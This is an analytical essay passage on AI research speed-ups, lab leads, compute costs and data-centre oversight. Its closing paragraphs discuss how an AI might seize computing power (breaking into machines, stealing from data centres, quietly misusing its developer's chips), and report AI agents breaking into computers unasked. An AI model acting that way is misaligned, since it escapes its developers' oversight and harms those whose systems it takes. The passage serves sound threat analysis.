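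The cost of running copies also favours the company with the most chips. When Chan and colleagues estimated a research workforce, they assumed that a day's work takes about 500,000 tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million tokens of output, so one AI researcher would cost about $20 a day, not counting the text it reads. Almost anyone could afford one, but a million would cost about $7 billion a year, nearly twice what Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $10 per million tokens (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so a million researchers would still cost almost $2 billion a year.

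A follower that stole the leader's model could fall behind again if it had fewer chips. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run a tenth as many AI researchers. In the equation behind r, the pace of research is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ. The leader would therefore improve ten times as fast as the follower if λ is 1, and about three times as fast if λ is 0.5.

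### What a three-month lead is worth

A three-month lead amounts to three months of progress at today's speed. But if the leader's research starts to run ten times as fast, it makes thirty months of today's progress in that time. Ord gives this as one reason recursive self-improvement makes it more likely that one competitor takes everything.

In the table, the leader is three months ahead when its AI takes over the research and its pace jumps tenfold. The follower's pace also jumps tenfold when it reaches the same level. All figures are in months of progress at today's speed.

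| Time since the leader sped up | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 month | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 months | 23 | 2 | 21 |
| 3 months | 33 | 3 | 30 |
| 6 months | 63 | 33 | 30 |

The follower is never more than three months behind in calendar time, since after six months it has reached the level the leader was at after three. But the gap in ability has grown tenfold, to thirty months of progress. At 14 points a year, that is 35 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By comparison, Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points.

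A follower could be no more than about nine days behind a leader this fast and still stay within three months' worth of progress. Learning the leader's method would not be enough if using it took a three-month training run. The follower would have to train in days, get most of its gains from post-training, or steal the weights. It would also need a comparable number of chips. It could also rent the leader's AI researchers, but only if the leader still sold access to them.

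In the example, the leader speeds up more abruptly than has happened so far. If AI takes over research gradually, the follower also speeds up before the leader has finished automating, so the gap grows more slowly. At twice the old pace, which is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, a three-month lead equals only six months of progress at the old pace. If limited compute kept research to five times today's pace, the same lead would equal fifteen months of progress at today's pace. If the leader's AI levelled off, the follower would catch up three months later.

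Sustaining ten times today's pace of research for a whole year is also near the fast end of most forecasts. Forethought gave it about a 20 per cent chance once AI has fully automated the research. Even at that pace, a three-month lead would amount to thirty months of progress at today's rate, far short of foom. For the same lead to amount to ten years of progress, research would have to run at forty times today's pace.

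A smaller advantage might still be enough to do great harm. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberattacks, and that rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack the leader first. But turning better AI into new weapons or medicines takes laboratory experiments and special materials, which gives followers more time than the table suggests.

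### A data centre instead of a basement

The leader in all these examples is a company with enormous data centres. A company cannot hide the construction of a site full of chips, or easily hide the electricity it uses, whereas Yudkowsky's small basement project could have reached superintelligence before anyone knew it existed. Epoch AI tracks chip imports country by country and has studied one of China's largest data centres. A government could refuse such a site power or stop its chip deliveries, but these checks are imperfect. Stewart (2026), in another October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

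Outsiders can see a data center but not what its chips are doing. The same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and run AI researchers in the afternoon, so AI could take over much of a company's research without outsiders knowing. Chan and colleagues say existing reporting rules either don't properly cover a company's internal use of AI or don't specify what the company must measure.

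People with ordinary computers get powerful AI too, but later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Someone with an ordinary computer would therefore start about a year behind, unless Byrnes is right that a new kind of AI needs very little compute.

Dependence on data centres also makes it harder for an AI to seize more computing power in the way Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. Breaking into computers may no longer be the main difficulty. The Hugging Face incident showed that AI agents can do it without being asked. In an Epoch AI experiment, the open model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The attacks let a web page read files on a visitor's computer.

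Most of the computers an AI system could break into would be of little use for running a frontier model. At one byte per weight, a model the size of Kimi K3 needs about 90 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each just to hold one copy. Home internet connections would also be far too slow for those cards to work well together. A smaller version would fit on fewer machines but would probably be less capable.

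To get much more computing power, an AI would have to rent or steal it from other data centres, whose owners measure use and send bills. Misusing the chips its developer already lets it run on might be easier, and only the developer could notice.
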